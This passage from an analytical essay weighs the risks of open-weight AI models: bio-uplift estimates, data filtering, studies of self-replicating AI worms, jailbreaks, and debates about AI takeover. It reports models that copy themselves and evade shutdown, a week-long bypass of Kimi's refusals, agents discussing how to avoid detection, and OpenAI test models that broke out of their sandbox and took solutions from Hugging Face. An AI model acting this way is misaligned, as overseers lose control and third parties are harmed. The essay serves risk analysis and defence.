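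The trials are also out of date. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as equal in general ability to a closed model from December 2025, so anyone can now download a more capable model than the novices used. Participants in the early trials sometimes lost time because the AI gave wrong answers, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But newer models still can't give a beginner manual skill or years of practice, so laboratory uplift may keep growing more slowly than test scores.

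Experts may benefit sooner than beginners. In an Anthropic test, 33 PhD-level biologists wrote plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable. The test covered only written plans, and there appears to be no published trial of whether AI helps experienced people in the laboratory. That is a serious gap, because someone with some training needs less help to become dangerous than a beginner.

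So far, the evidence from completed tasks suggests that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most. It can't establish that current open-weight models are below the novice threshold, and it provides almost no information about the expert threshold.

### What would a month of exposure cost?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in 2025 that publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation. This is an average over the possible outcomes for a year, including a few in which a pandemic kills tens of millions and nearly all the rest in which nobody extra dies.

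Greenblatt thought these releases would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 by somewhat more than 0.1%. Covid-19 killed around 30 million people by Greenblatt's figure, which is much higher than the 7 million confirmed deaths that Guerra cites. The calculation is:

expected deaths per year = added yearly chance × average deaths per pandemic

With an added chance of exactly 0.1% and 30 million deaths, this gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take either an added chance of about 0.33% at 30 million deaths or an average of 100 million deaths at 0.1%. Greenblatt's argument relies partly on a higher average, because the number of deaths in a pandemic has no obvious ceiling and the rare worst cases raise the average.

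A rate of 100,000 expected deaths per year of exposure is about 8,300 per month. A five-month lag would therefore save about 42,000 lives in expectation, if closed models had good safeguards in the meantime. If defences took three years to build, there would still be about 260,000 expected deaths over the remaining 31 months. These figures are based on a constant monthly risk, though Greenblatt expects it to rise as models improve.

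**The number of attackers.** The estimate depends heavily on how many people would try. Greenblatt doesn't break the figure down this way, but suppose that each competent attempt has an extra 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic because of the model, and that such a pandemic kills 100 million people on average:

| Competent attempts | Added yearly chance of a pandemic | Expected deaths per year | Expected deaths per month |
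|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 0.01% | 10,000 | 830 |
| One a year | 0.1% | 100,000 | 8,300 |
| Ten a year | 1% | 1 million | 83,000 |

Nobody knows which row is closest. Critics of the estimate point out that terrorists could already use simple methods to do far more damage than they do, and that few seem interested in killing as many people as possible. Greenblatt agrees that this lowers the risk but doubts anyone can be sure the number of attempts is close to zero. A single well-publicised attack could also inspire others, as mass shootings have.

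Tse and colleagues offer another reason to expect few attackers at first. They expect well-resourced groups to carry out most misuse of the largest open-weight models, because running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This is probably true of retraining a very large model from scratch on new material. The argument is less convincing for someone who only wants answers, since people can rent the hardware and other developers posted altered copies of GLM-5.3 within days. The number of possible users also grows as smaller models catch up.

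The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year applies only if models are above the novice threshold. In 2025, Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, if properly tested, would be above the thresholds in companies' safety policies. If the same chance applied to today's open-weight models, the expected number of deaths would be about 35,000 a year. The chance could be higher because current models are much stronger than o3, or lower because of the weak laboratory results.

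The absence of an attack so far hardly helps to decide between them. The quiet autumn after GLM-5.3's release was real evidence about hacking, because criminals attack software every day. But if Greenblatt is right about an added yearly chance of 0.1%, any given year still has a 99.9% chance of passing without such a pandemic. Comparable evidence about pandemics would probably take centuries to gather, rather than the months it takes for hacking.

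### Could such releases still save lives?

Despite the expected deaths, Greenblatt thought that releasing models at this level would probably do more good than harm, because it would reduce the larger risk of AI systems taking control from humans.

The ordinary benefits of open weights aren't enough to support that conclusion. If each life is worth $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that publishing the weights, rather than offering the same model as a closed service, would add that much to the economy.

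The case for releasing weights rests on safety research. Access to the weights lets researchers outside the big companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it however they like. Open releases also show the public and governments what AI can do, which may lead them to take the danger more seriously. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed by takeover and other AI risks at perhaps 20%.

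Twenty percent of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people. On those numbers, a year of open releases would offset its 100,000 expected deaths if it reduced the larger toll by one part in 16,000, which almost any real contribution to safety would do.

The same arithmetic makes the argument fragile, because open releases would double the harm if they increased the takeover risk by one part in 16,000. Greenblatt mentions that outside researchers could increase the risk by using the weights to advance AI's general abilities. No one can measure effects this small, so the conclusion depends on judging whether the overall effect is good or bad.

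People who think the chance of takeover is far below 30% will also find the trade much less attractive. So will those who expect governments and companies to handle later risks well, as Greenblatt acknowledges.

Another objection is that safety researchers rarely need the largest models. In a discussion of the estimate, one critic said they had made little use of the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and worked mainly with much smaller models. Small models reach dangerous levels of biological skill later than large ones, so developers could publish small models and keep the largest ones closed, which would preserve most of the research benefit and postpone much of the risk. Greenblatt expected large open-weight models to become more useful to researchers as their tools improved, but was unsure. Giving outside researchers deeper access to closed models would also weaken the case for publishing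 weights.

Such releases also raise a question of fairness, because the people who would die in a pandemic have not agreed to bear the risk in exchange for better safety research. Greenblatt takes a version of this concern seriously, calling such a release an aggressive step for a company to take on its own and preferring that an impartial, legitimate body decide. Greenblatt advised people mainly worried about takeover not to campaign against these releases, but did not campaign for them.

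Greenblatt thought open releases would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or sustain and copy themselves. Models that could greatly speed up weapons research would also make the biological harm much greater.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Greenblatt also argued that any company releasing such a model should at least remove virology from its training data. A model that wasn't trained on the relevant papers can give poor answers even when it doesn't refuse.

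*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the effect of filtering text about dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications) out of language models' training data. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but poorly on tests used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by retraining the models on biology texts. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of this retraining, covering 300 million tokens.

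Training for 10,000 steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker who fails after 10,000 steps can keep going. The cost would be higher for the largest models. The attacker would also need to find good training material and know how to use it, which may be harder than paying for the computing.

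Filtering seems to hold up less well in specialised biological models, which work with protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models trained without certain families of proteins. Retraining on the missing families restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing power to recover, so filtering does make restoration harder, but once one person posts a restored model, everyone else can download it. Other tests have found that models can still learn some of the excluded knowledge from permitted data.

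A capable model may also be able to work out much of what filtering removed from its training data if a user supplies the missing papers or connects it to a search engine. This gets easier as models become better at reasoning from unfamiliar material. Filtering is probably more useful against novices, who may not know which papers to look for, than against experts, who often do.

Companies have a commercial reason to resist filtering biology out of training data, because some of their customers are biologists. The commercial loss would be smaller for models used mainly for mathematics or programming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless treats careful choice of training data as a main way to make open-weight models resist harmful retraining. It also says that a worst-case assessment has to include what a malicious user could do by retraining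 the model.

Stronger AI may make that retraining easier. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that frontier systems may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out of biological tools. These systems may also help non-experts use tools that once required expertise. If so, progress at the frontier would make older open-weight tools more dangerous even if the tools stayed the same.

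## What if an open model could sustain and copy itself?

Hacking and bioterrorism both involve a person who wants to do harm and uses a model to help. In autonomous replication, a model obtains resources, runs copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. It has to do four things:

1. Obtain money or computing power.
2. Obtain its own weights.
3. Install the weights on another machine and run the copy.
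4. Keep copies running when bills fall due, machines fail and people try to remove them.

METR described a version of this danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Companies have since given it less weight. Air, Volkov and colleagues note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that Anthropic's safety policy once required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate, but the 2026 version drops that threshold. OpenAI still researches self-replication but no longer makes releases depend on it.

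### Why open models face a lower bar

To copy itself, an open-weight model can download its own weights, while a closed model would have to steal them from its developer. When Air and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, it could break into a server and install a working model there, but it installed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen because it had no access to its own weights.

Suppose a closed model has a 1% chance of getting its weights out and a 60% chance of succeeding at each of the other three stages. It would complete all four stages about 0.2% of the time. An equally capable open-weight model, whose weights are already public, would do so about 22% of the time. Even if the closed model never failed at the other three stages, it would succeed only 1% of the time.

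An open-weight model could therefore cross this danger threshold before, or at the same time as, a stronger closed model. The threshold argument relied on closed models crossing first, with the lag giving defenders some warning. Defenders can still get a warning by testing whether closed models can install open weights, as Opus did.

### What tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results from RepliBench, the institute's set of 20 replication tests. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the tests, the best model's success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. All the tasks were simplified, and RepliBench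 scores each skill separately, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do everything in sequence.

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade have since tested longer sequences with open-weight models, telling models to break into a server and copy themselves onto it. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of 48 attempts (33%), the same rate as GPT-5.4, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. A larger Qwen model took full control of the server in 64% of attempts but produced a working copy in only 19%, so copying was a bigger obstacle than hacking.

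In the most striking run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. But the researchers had built each target with one easy flaw and no defences, and had stored login details where real websites rarely keep them.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, built around an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics chip. In 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines in seven days. It also read published security warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

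Many of those 20 machines didn't hold a complete copy. Small devices sent their queries to infected machines with graphics chips, so the worm's survival depended on the machines that could run the model. The researchers also wrote elaborate software to supply information the model lacked, so their result is good evidence of what a skilled person could launch, but weaker evidence of what a model could do by itself.

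The newest study, Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), tested whether models could spread across cheap household devices. GLM-5.2 completed the sequence on all eight simulated devices in four of five trials and on seven in the other. Its weights had been public for almost four months when Anthropic published the result, so anyone who waited for this evidence before preparing started late.

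GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself, however. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device, according to *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* from Tom's Hardware. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, far too many for a television box. The models that fit on such devices can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

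Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. A model with 9 billion parameters has already got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. ynet's *כמו וירוס* ("Like a virus") reports that success rose from 45% to over 80% when earlier copies left later ones notes on what they had learned.

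Several parts of the process remain unshown outside test conditions:

| Stage | Shown in tests | Not yet shown in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Money or computing power | Simplified purchases and break-ins to weak servers | Paying for itself over months, or finding many vulnerable machines that can run it |
| Weights | Copying or downloading open weights | Nothing further is needed for an open-weight model |
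| Running a copy | Full copies on prepared servers | A small model copying itself across ordinary household devices |
| Keeping copies running | Seven days on an isolated network | Surviving for months while people try to remove it |

Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is finding servers that have suitable chips and that current open-weight models can break into, but they didn't test this. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly". In May 2026, O'Reilly knew of no case of a model copying itself to another machine outside a test.

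### Who or what wants the copies to persist?

In ordinary misuse, the user supplies the goal and can remove any refusals that get in the way. A self-sustaining copy has no user to keep directing it, so its inclination to keep going must come from the model itself or from whoever altered it.

A model needs no inclination of its own to copy itself if a person instructs it to. In the run across three continents, each copy passed the original instruction to the next. A model with its published dispositions can still break such a chain by refusing. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 first attempts, or 62%. If every copy refused that often, only about 5% of chains would get through three steps. But anyone who plans to release a worm can first remove the refusals at low cost, and every copy will inherit the change, so the dispositions that matter in a deliberate launch are mostly the ones the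 launcher chose.

An agent given a long task and network access might copy itself without being told to, because more computing power or a backup would help it finish. In this case, nobody has removed the model's safeguards to prepare it for copying itself, so the dispositions its developer gave it matter a great deal. A corrigible model would ask before taking the extra machines and would stop when told to.

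The evidence on whether models try to copy themselves unprompted is mixed. As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found no models spontaneously attempting to replicate. But Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a computing cluster and came under operational pressure. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests a motive: developers train models to solve problems aggressively by any means available, and more computing power helps with most problems.

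There are also signs that AI agents have acted online in ways nobody planned. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* describes a Reuters report that agents from OpenAI used a German programming wiki as a noticeboard, made more than 15,000 edits and discussed how to avoid detection. OpenAI said it couldn't respond meaningfully to research it hadn't been able to review. Even if the report is right, the agents weren't copying themselves. OpenAI can also shut down agents on its own servers, while no developer can shut down downloaded copies of a model.

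Even if very few copies of a model are disposed to sustain and copy themselves, those few could start a lasting population, so the model's average refusal rate is a poor measure of this risk. Copies that stop when asked or don't renew their servers disappear, leaving those that persist, which may multiply. GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads in one month. If one download in 100,000 led to a successful attempt, that month's downloads would produce about four of them.

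Persistent copies wouldn't necessarily evolve into more persistent ones. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that evolution needs inherited variation, which exact copies of a weight file don't have. When Hintze let very small language models mutate their own weights, the lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and stalled. When a somewhat larger model taught its successor, the process took days of computing and passed on only part of the first model's knowledge.

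The notes in Anthropic's tests are a possible way around this limit. Copies with identical weights can leave different notes, and later copies can inherit the useful ones, so methods for spreading could improve while the weights stay the same. Nobody has tested whether this would continue for many generations.

### Can a copy pay its rent?

Suppose a copy needs a server with eight graphics chips (GPUs) at a round price of $2 per GPU-hour. A month has about 730 hours:

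8 × $2 × 730 = $11,680

Each copy has to earn about $11,700 a month to keep running. Copies of smaller models can earn less. In May 2026, Air and colleagues estimated the rent at $5 to $8 an hour for the two H100 chips that ran the larger Qwen model, and $1 to $2 an hour for the single A100 that ran Qwen3.6-27B.

| Rented hardware | Monthly rent | $20 jobs needed each month |
|---|---|---|
| One A100 | $730–1,460 | 37–73 |
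| Two H100s | $3,650–5,840 | 183–292 |
| Eight GPUs at $2 an hour each | $11,680 | 584 |

The population can grow only if copies earn more than their rent. A copy that earns 10% more than its rent needs ten months to save one month's rent for a second copy.

The best real-world evidence on whether AI agents can earn money comes from iLands, a platform where agents have to pay for their own computing. Dagens PS reports that an agent called Wren offered a local American newspaper a 700-word article for $75. By late September, Wren had earned nothing and had enough money left to run for five days. Another agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes agents that sent begging emails, including one that had received no orders in 26 days.

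The company counted more than 89,000 agents on iLands in early October, and 173 had gone dormant in September because they ran out of money. The rest were not necessarily supporting themselves, since many may have been new or had money from their creators. The agents in the news may also be unusually bad at business, but they still fell far short of 37 paid jobs a month.

**A model's survival and its earnings depend on different things.** In one respect, autonomous replication is an absolute hazard, because renting a server, installing software and restarting after a crash don't become harder when someone releases a better model. A model that can do these things today will still be able to next year, however far behind the frontier it has fallen.

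A copy's earnings depend on how it compares with other models, because customers can buy the same work elsewhere. Suppose a copy pays $11,700 a month in rent and does 600 jobs a month at $20 each. It takes in $12,000, enough to keep running. If a stronger or more efficient model then offers the same job for $15, the copy has to match that price, and its income falls to $9,000. It can no longer pay its rent, even though it is as capable as before.

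Publishing a model's weights makes it easier for the model to copy itself but harder for the copies to earn money legitimately, because anyone can rent out the same model in competition with them. A legitimate company can buy computing in bulk, serve many customers at once and advertise openly. A copy in hiding would have trouble selling the same service at a profit.

Crime is a more promising market for a trailing model, because stronger closed models won't compete there if their safeguards stop them from committing fraud. Zhou and Freeman mention that a model might scam people to get computing credits. It would still have to compete with human criminals, some of them using the same weights, and its potential victims would be getting better at spotting scams.

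A copy can also avoid rent altogether by stealing computing power. Guan and colleagues note that each new infection then costs the attacker nothing extra. In that case, the population survives if copies spread faster than people remove them. As a rough guide:

new copies per copy = copies made per day × days before removal

If a copy makes a new one every ten days and lasts five days on average, each copy produces an average of half a new copy and the population dies out. If it lasts 20 days, each produces two and the population grows until it runs out of suitable machines. A model that spreads slowly can therefore persist on devices that nobody checks. On well-monitored servers it has to spread much faster, and defenders with stronger AI may be able to find it sooner. Survival on stolen machines therefore depends on the model's capability relative to the defenders' AI, except on machines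 their owners neglect, where only its absolute capability matters.

### Catastrophe, nuisance or neither?

Amodei warned in September 2026 that within a year or less, AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices). The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the warning raised eyebrows among security specialists.

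The damage could be large. NotPetya, a worm released in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage with a fixed set of attacks. Software makers could stop such worms by fixing the flaws they used. A worm that runs a language model can look for a different way in, and The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that there would be no central point from which to switch it off.

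On household devices, though, such a population would have very little computing power. Zhou and Freeman's team ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. If the model had to write 100,000 tokens to make a new copy, each copy would take about three days, which fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that a population would take days to double.

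Infecting more devices adds less computing power than one might expect. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a botnet that included more than 1.8 million Android devices. If all of them could run the model as well as the television boxes did, they would form 120,000 groups of 15 and produce about 47,000 tokens a second in total, roughly enough for 900 chatbot conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A botnet of that size could still do damage by flooding websites with traffic, but botnets already do this without language models.

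These figures support the view that replicators would be a lasting nuisance. Zhou and Freeman describe one possible form as a slow "digital slime mold" living on insecure devices. They recommend making devices harder to infect and preparing for some replicators to be "here to stay". People already live with spam, fraud and conventional botnets in much the same way. Replicators would permanently increase security work and occasionally cause serious incidents.

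Self-sustaining copies may also amount to very little. Hintze expects people would easily notice a current large model spreading in secret, though better hardware and algorithms could change that. O'Reilly similarly argues that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would be easy to notice. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI. Smaller models would also be less conspicuous, since 9 billion parameters at four bits each take up only about 4.5 gigabytes, but models that small haven't yet managed the whole sequence.

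On present evidence, open-weight models can't yet sustain themselves without a person's help. The most likely next step is a population of self-copying models that persists as a nuisance. There are already enough insecure devices for this, but small models would need to be somewhat better. Someone will probably launch the first such population on purpose, since that person can choose the model, remove its refusals and write software to cover its weaknesses.

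To cause a catastrophe, copies that could sustain themselves would also need to take over a large number of data-centre chips without the chips' owners noticing, or have an ability that is dangerous even if only a few copies have it, such as expert help with biological weapons. Anthropic's experiments didn't show replication through commercial data centres. Copies that tried to take control from humans would also have to get past stronger AI systems, if those systems were on the humans' side.

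The lag may not keep such a population weak, because the copies don't have to keep their original weights. GLM-5.2 installed a model other than itself, and the copies in Palisade's test carried their instructions with them. A population could do both, keeping its instructions while switching to a better model whenever a developer published one. If it could find machines big enough to run each new model, it would stay a few months behind the frontier instead of falling further behind each year. The new model's dispositions would then matter again, because a model that refused the inherited instructions would end that line of copies unless the old model had first removed the new one's refusals.

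## When do the stakes of a model's dispositions depend on its rank?

A model's rank among AI systems matters most when the model has to overcome other systems to do harm, or when it helps build them. Rank matters much less when a person misuses a model or when a model is careless at work, though the model's dispositions matter more in the second case. A determined criminal can remove a model's refusals whether it is the best in the world or the tenth best. A model that is a reckless office assistant can also do damage at any rank, but its own dispositions cause that damage.

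### Misuse

Since a determined user can override an open-weight model's refusals, the danger depends on what the model can do and who can get hold of it.

CBS News describes how the security company Mindgard got past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 without altering the weights. A researcher interfered with the model's built-in instructions and got it to respond as though it were in a sealed test environment. At first Kimi still refused some requests, such as how to plan a bombing, though it would explain how to build a bomb. It then wrote instructions for a second assistant with fewer restrictions, which gave more detailed answers. The process took a week. Like CAISI's biology questions, this shows how readily the model answered but doesn't measure how much it would help a terrorist.

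Refusals do stop some people. Suppose 100 people a year ask a model to help with an attack, and 90 give up when it refuses. The ten who keep going are probably the most determined and the most likely to succeed, and they can easily find one of the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face.

A stronger closed model makes little difference to these people if it refuses their requests. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently in SaferAI's hacking test that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. GLM-5.2 was weaker but refused nothing, so it would have been more useful to a criminal. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

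Criminals can sometimes misuse closed models too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many subjects on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Until the developer fixes such a flaw, the best model available to a criminal may be a closed one.

Rank can still affect whether an attack succeeds, because defenders with better AI may have repaired the target. This effect depends on the model's ability relative to the defenders' AI, but a lower rank doesn't make the model's refusals harder to remove.

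### Reckless conduct in ordinary work

Most people who use AI models don't want to hurt anyone. The danger in ordinary work is that a model pursues its task without enough care for what else it affects. An agent might delete records to free up space, or use a password it found because the task was easier that way. A rough estimate of the damage is:

expected damage = number of tasks × chance of a reckless act per task × average damage per act

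Ability and authority both affect the average damage. A model that only drafts letters can't do much harm, while one that controls a company's servers can. Rank doesn't appear in the formula at all, so a cheap trailing model can do more damage than the leader if people use it more. Nobody seems to have published comparable incident rates for open-weight and closed models, so the figures below are invented:

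| | Leading closed model | Trailing open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1 million | 10 million |
| Reckless acts | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 1 in 50,000 tasks |
| Average damage per act | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected damage a month | $500,000 | $2 million |

The best-documented example of this kind of conduct comes from closed models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype had broken into Hugging Face while taking the attack-building test ExploitGym. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages to their test environment, and used it to work their way to a machine that was online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and took them from its production database. OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving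 the test.

OpenAI had asked the models to hack, reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses for customers. An agent doing a company's accounts wouldn't have this encouragement, but a disposition to treat every barrier as part of the problem to solve would be dangerous there too.

A weaker model with the same disposition would have stayed stuck inside the test environment. Greater ability therefore makes recklessness more dangerous, but the danger depends on the model's ability relative to the barriers around it. When an open-weight model can do what the prototype did in July, its recklessness will be just as dangerous, unless people have strengthened the barriers by then.

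OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity, and the company deactivated the prototype. A business that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has to notice such activity itself, and any correction it makes applies only to that copy. But the business has no reason to make the model more reckless, so good dispositions that a developer builds in before release are likely to survive in ordinary work. That is probably where a developer's care over dispositions does the most good.

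### A contest for control

A model that tried to take power from people and keep it would have to overcome both human institutions and any AI systems on their side. Rank is central to such a contest. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over the world, thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned, meaning that they want what people want them to want. Kokotajlo (2025) writes in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that it may be acceptable for less powerful AIs to be misaligned.

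**Stealing strategies.** Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued for this kind of optimism. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and 99 groups of people control 1% each. If every group can use its share as effectively as the AI does, people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has a strategy that gains them about as much. The influence people gain must also be flexible, because they don't yet know what they will want to do with it.

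Runaway copies of an open-weight model would correspond to the 1%. They would start with few resources and use them less well than frontier systems could. If people have frontier AI on their side, each of the 99 groups should do better than the copies. This is probably the best support for the lag argument's claim that stronger systems can contain weaker ones.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true and lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may learn to build very capable AI without learning to align it. In that case, they couldn't use AI to gain influence for themselves, however many resources they had.

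Some of the other failures would help even a trailing model. An AI that doesn't care about people can threaten to release a plague, and people can't make a matching threat. It can also put everything it has into gaining influence, while people want to spend most of their resources on living well. If people devote only a tenth of their resources to the contest, an AI with 1% of the total could end up with about 9% of the influence:

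1 / (1 + 0.1 × 99) ≈ 0.09

One critic compared relying on the assumption to planning to copy your opponent in a gunfight, which fails if the opponent's strategy is to shoot first. Others replied that the assumption is only that an equally good strategy exists, so nobody has to wait and copy the opponent's. That answers the logical objection, but it doesn't help people who don't know they are in a contest. Christiano adds that a large majority usually has a simpler option, which is to stop the minority from doing the harmful thing.

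Another criticism is that a corrigible AI, which defers to people's judgement, will inherit their mistakes. A chess player who insists on understanding every move will lose to a strong program, even if an equally strong program advises them. Christiano answers that a corrigible AI should follow what its users would want on reflection, including their wish to gain useful resources and stay in control. The critics worried that such an AI might keep running when its user tried to switch it off, if it judged that the user would, on reflection, want it to continue. So a defender can either wait for approval and lose some of its lead, or keep its speed and become harder to control, a choice that runaway copies don't face.

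Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a human brain, doubts that good systems could stop out-of-control ones. There may be a period when no good systems exist, because nobody has yet solved alignment. Even after that, out-of-control systems could use methods that well-behaved systems couldn't, such as stealing, lying and causing wars, blackouts or pandemics. Out-of-control systems also wouldn't have to coordinate people with different beliefs and goals. Byrnes adds that having superior numbers is little use if people don't realise they are in a fight.

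Byrnes writes about systems with at least human-like general ability, so the argument doesn't apply in full to today's open-weight models. Many of the extra options are better for causing destruction than for keeping power. An AI that still needs people to generate electricity and make chips would destroy itself by killing them, though Byrnes expects that dependence to last years rather than decades.

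For models behind the frontier, the most important options are those that require a fixed level of capability, regardless of how capable other models are. One example is releasing a pandemic virus, which a model could threaten to do as leverage. A model's low rank then protects people much less, because part of its leverage depends on its absolute capability.

**More effort on both sides.** Both attackers and defenders will gain from better AI, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled this for software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, defenders find D of them and attackers find A, each at random. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, so the number they can expect to have is:

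usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

With N at 100, the results are as follows. The last column extends their model to attackers whose AI is only half as good at finding flaws:

| Flaws defenders find | Usable flaws, equal attackers | Usable flaws, attackers half as good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

As both sides improve, attackers benefit first, and defenders benefit once they have found more than half of the flaws. A weaker attacker gains less at every stage, but the danger still rises before it falls, and it gets close to zero only when defenders find nearly all of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern for land invasions. A wall along half of a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an army can go through the gap.

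The model leaves out new flaws and assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If the two sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. An open-weight model trained on a closed model's answers might find more of the same flaws as that model than is usual, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Some real-world evidence suggests that attackers aren't keeping up with the discovery of flaws. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that databases of exploited flaws are growing significantly more slowly than databases of known flaws. But a flaw is recorded as exploited only if someone notices the attack.

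Missile defence works differently. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a ship, the defender fires D interceptors, each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has a chance Q of hitting. The expected number of hits is:

hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If the defender fires one interceptor per missile and each has a 90% chance of stopping its target, an average of one missile gets through out of 10, and 100 out of 1,000. More spending on both sides therefore helps the attacker without limit, unless the defender can fill the sky with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt.

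When a model tries to deceive people or recruit helpers in a contest for control, defenders have to stop each new attempt, as in missile defence. They can't fix a finite list of flaws once, as they could when repairing software. If they stop 99.9% of attempts, a thousand attempts still have a 63% chance of at least one success. Published weights make it easy to keep trying, so the number of copies matters as well as their rank.

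**How large a lead is enough?** Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. Kokotajlo replied that defenders six months behind a hostile superintelligence would probably lose, because it could find a strategy they had missed or sabotage their preparations. He thought being within three months might be enough, but the extra work of making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than that. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, answered that a six-month delay seemed fine, since building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

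Both arguments assume a hostile leader and a friendly follower. With open-weight models, people usually worry about the reverse, and each argument then has the opposite implication. If a six-month lead is decisive, trustworthy frontier systems should beat a hostile open-weight model, but if it hardly matters, the present lag gives those systems little advantage. It is therefore hard to find the lag reassuring while also hoping that a friendly open-weight model would protect people from a hostile leader, unless defence is much easier than attack.

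Kokotajlo also assumes very fast progress, which makes a six-month lag a huge gap in ability. Davidson's case gets stronger the slower progress is.

### What protection by stronger systems requires

Stronger AI systems protect people from a weaker one only if several things are true at once:

- The stronger systems are themselves trustworthy.
- People use them for defence.
- The protection reaches the target.
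- The attacker has no large advantage over the defender.

If each of these had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all were true. Each can fail in ways that people have already seen or described in some detail.

**The stronger systems may not be trustworthy.** When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they were the strongest AI systems involved. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the attacking models' refusals, so the incident doesn't show how its released models would behave, but nobody had told the attacking models to leave the test environment.

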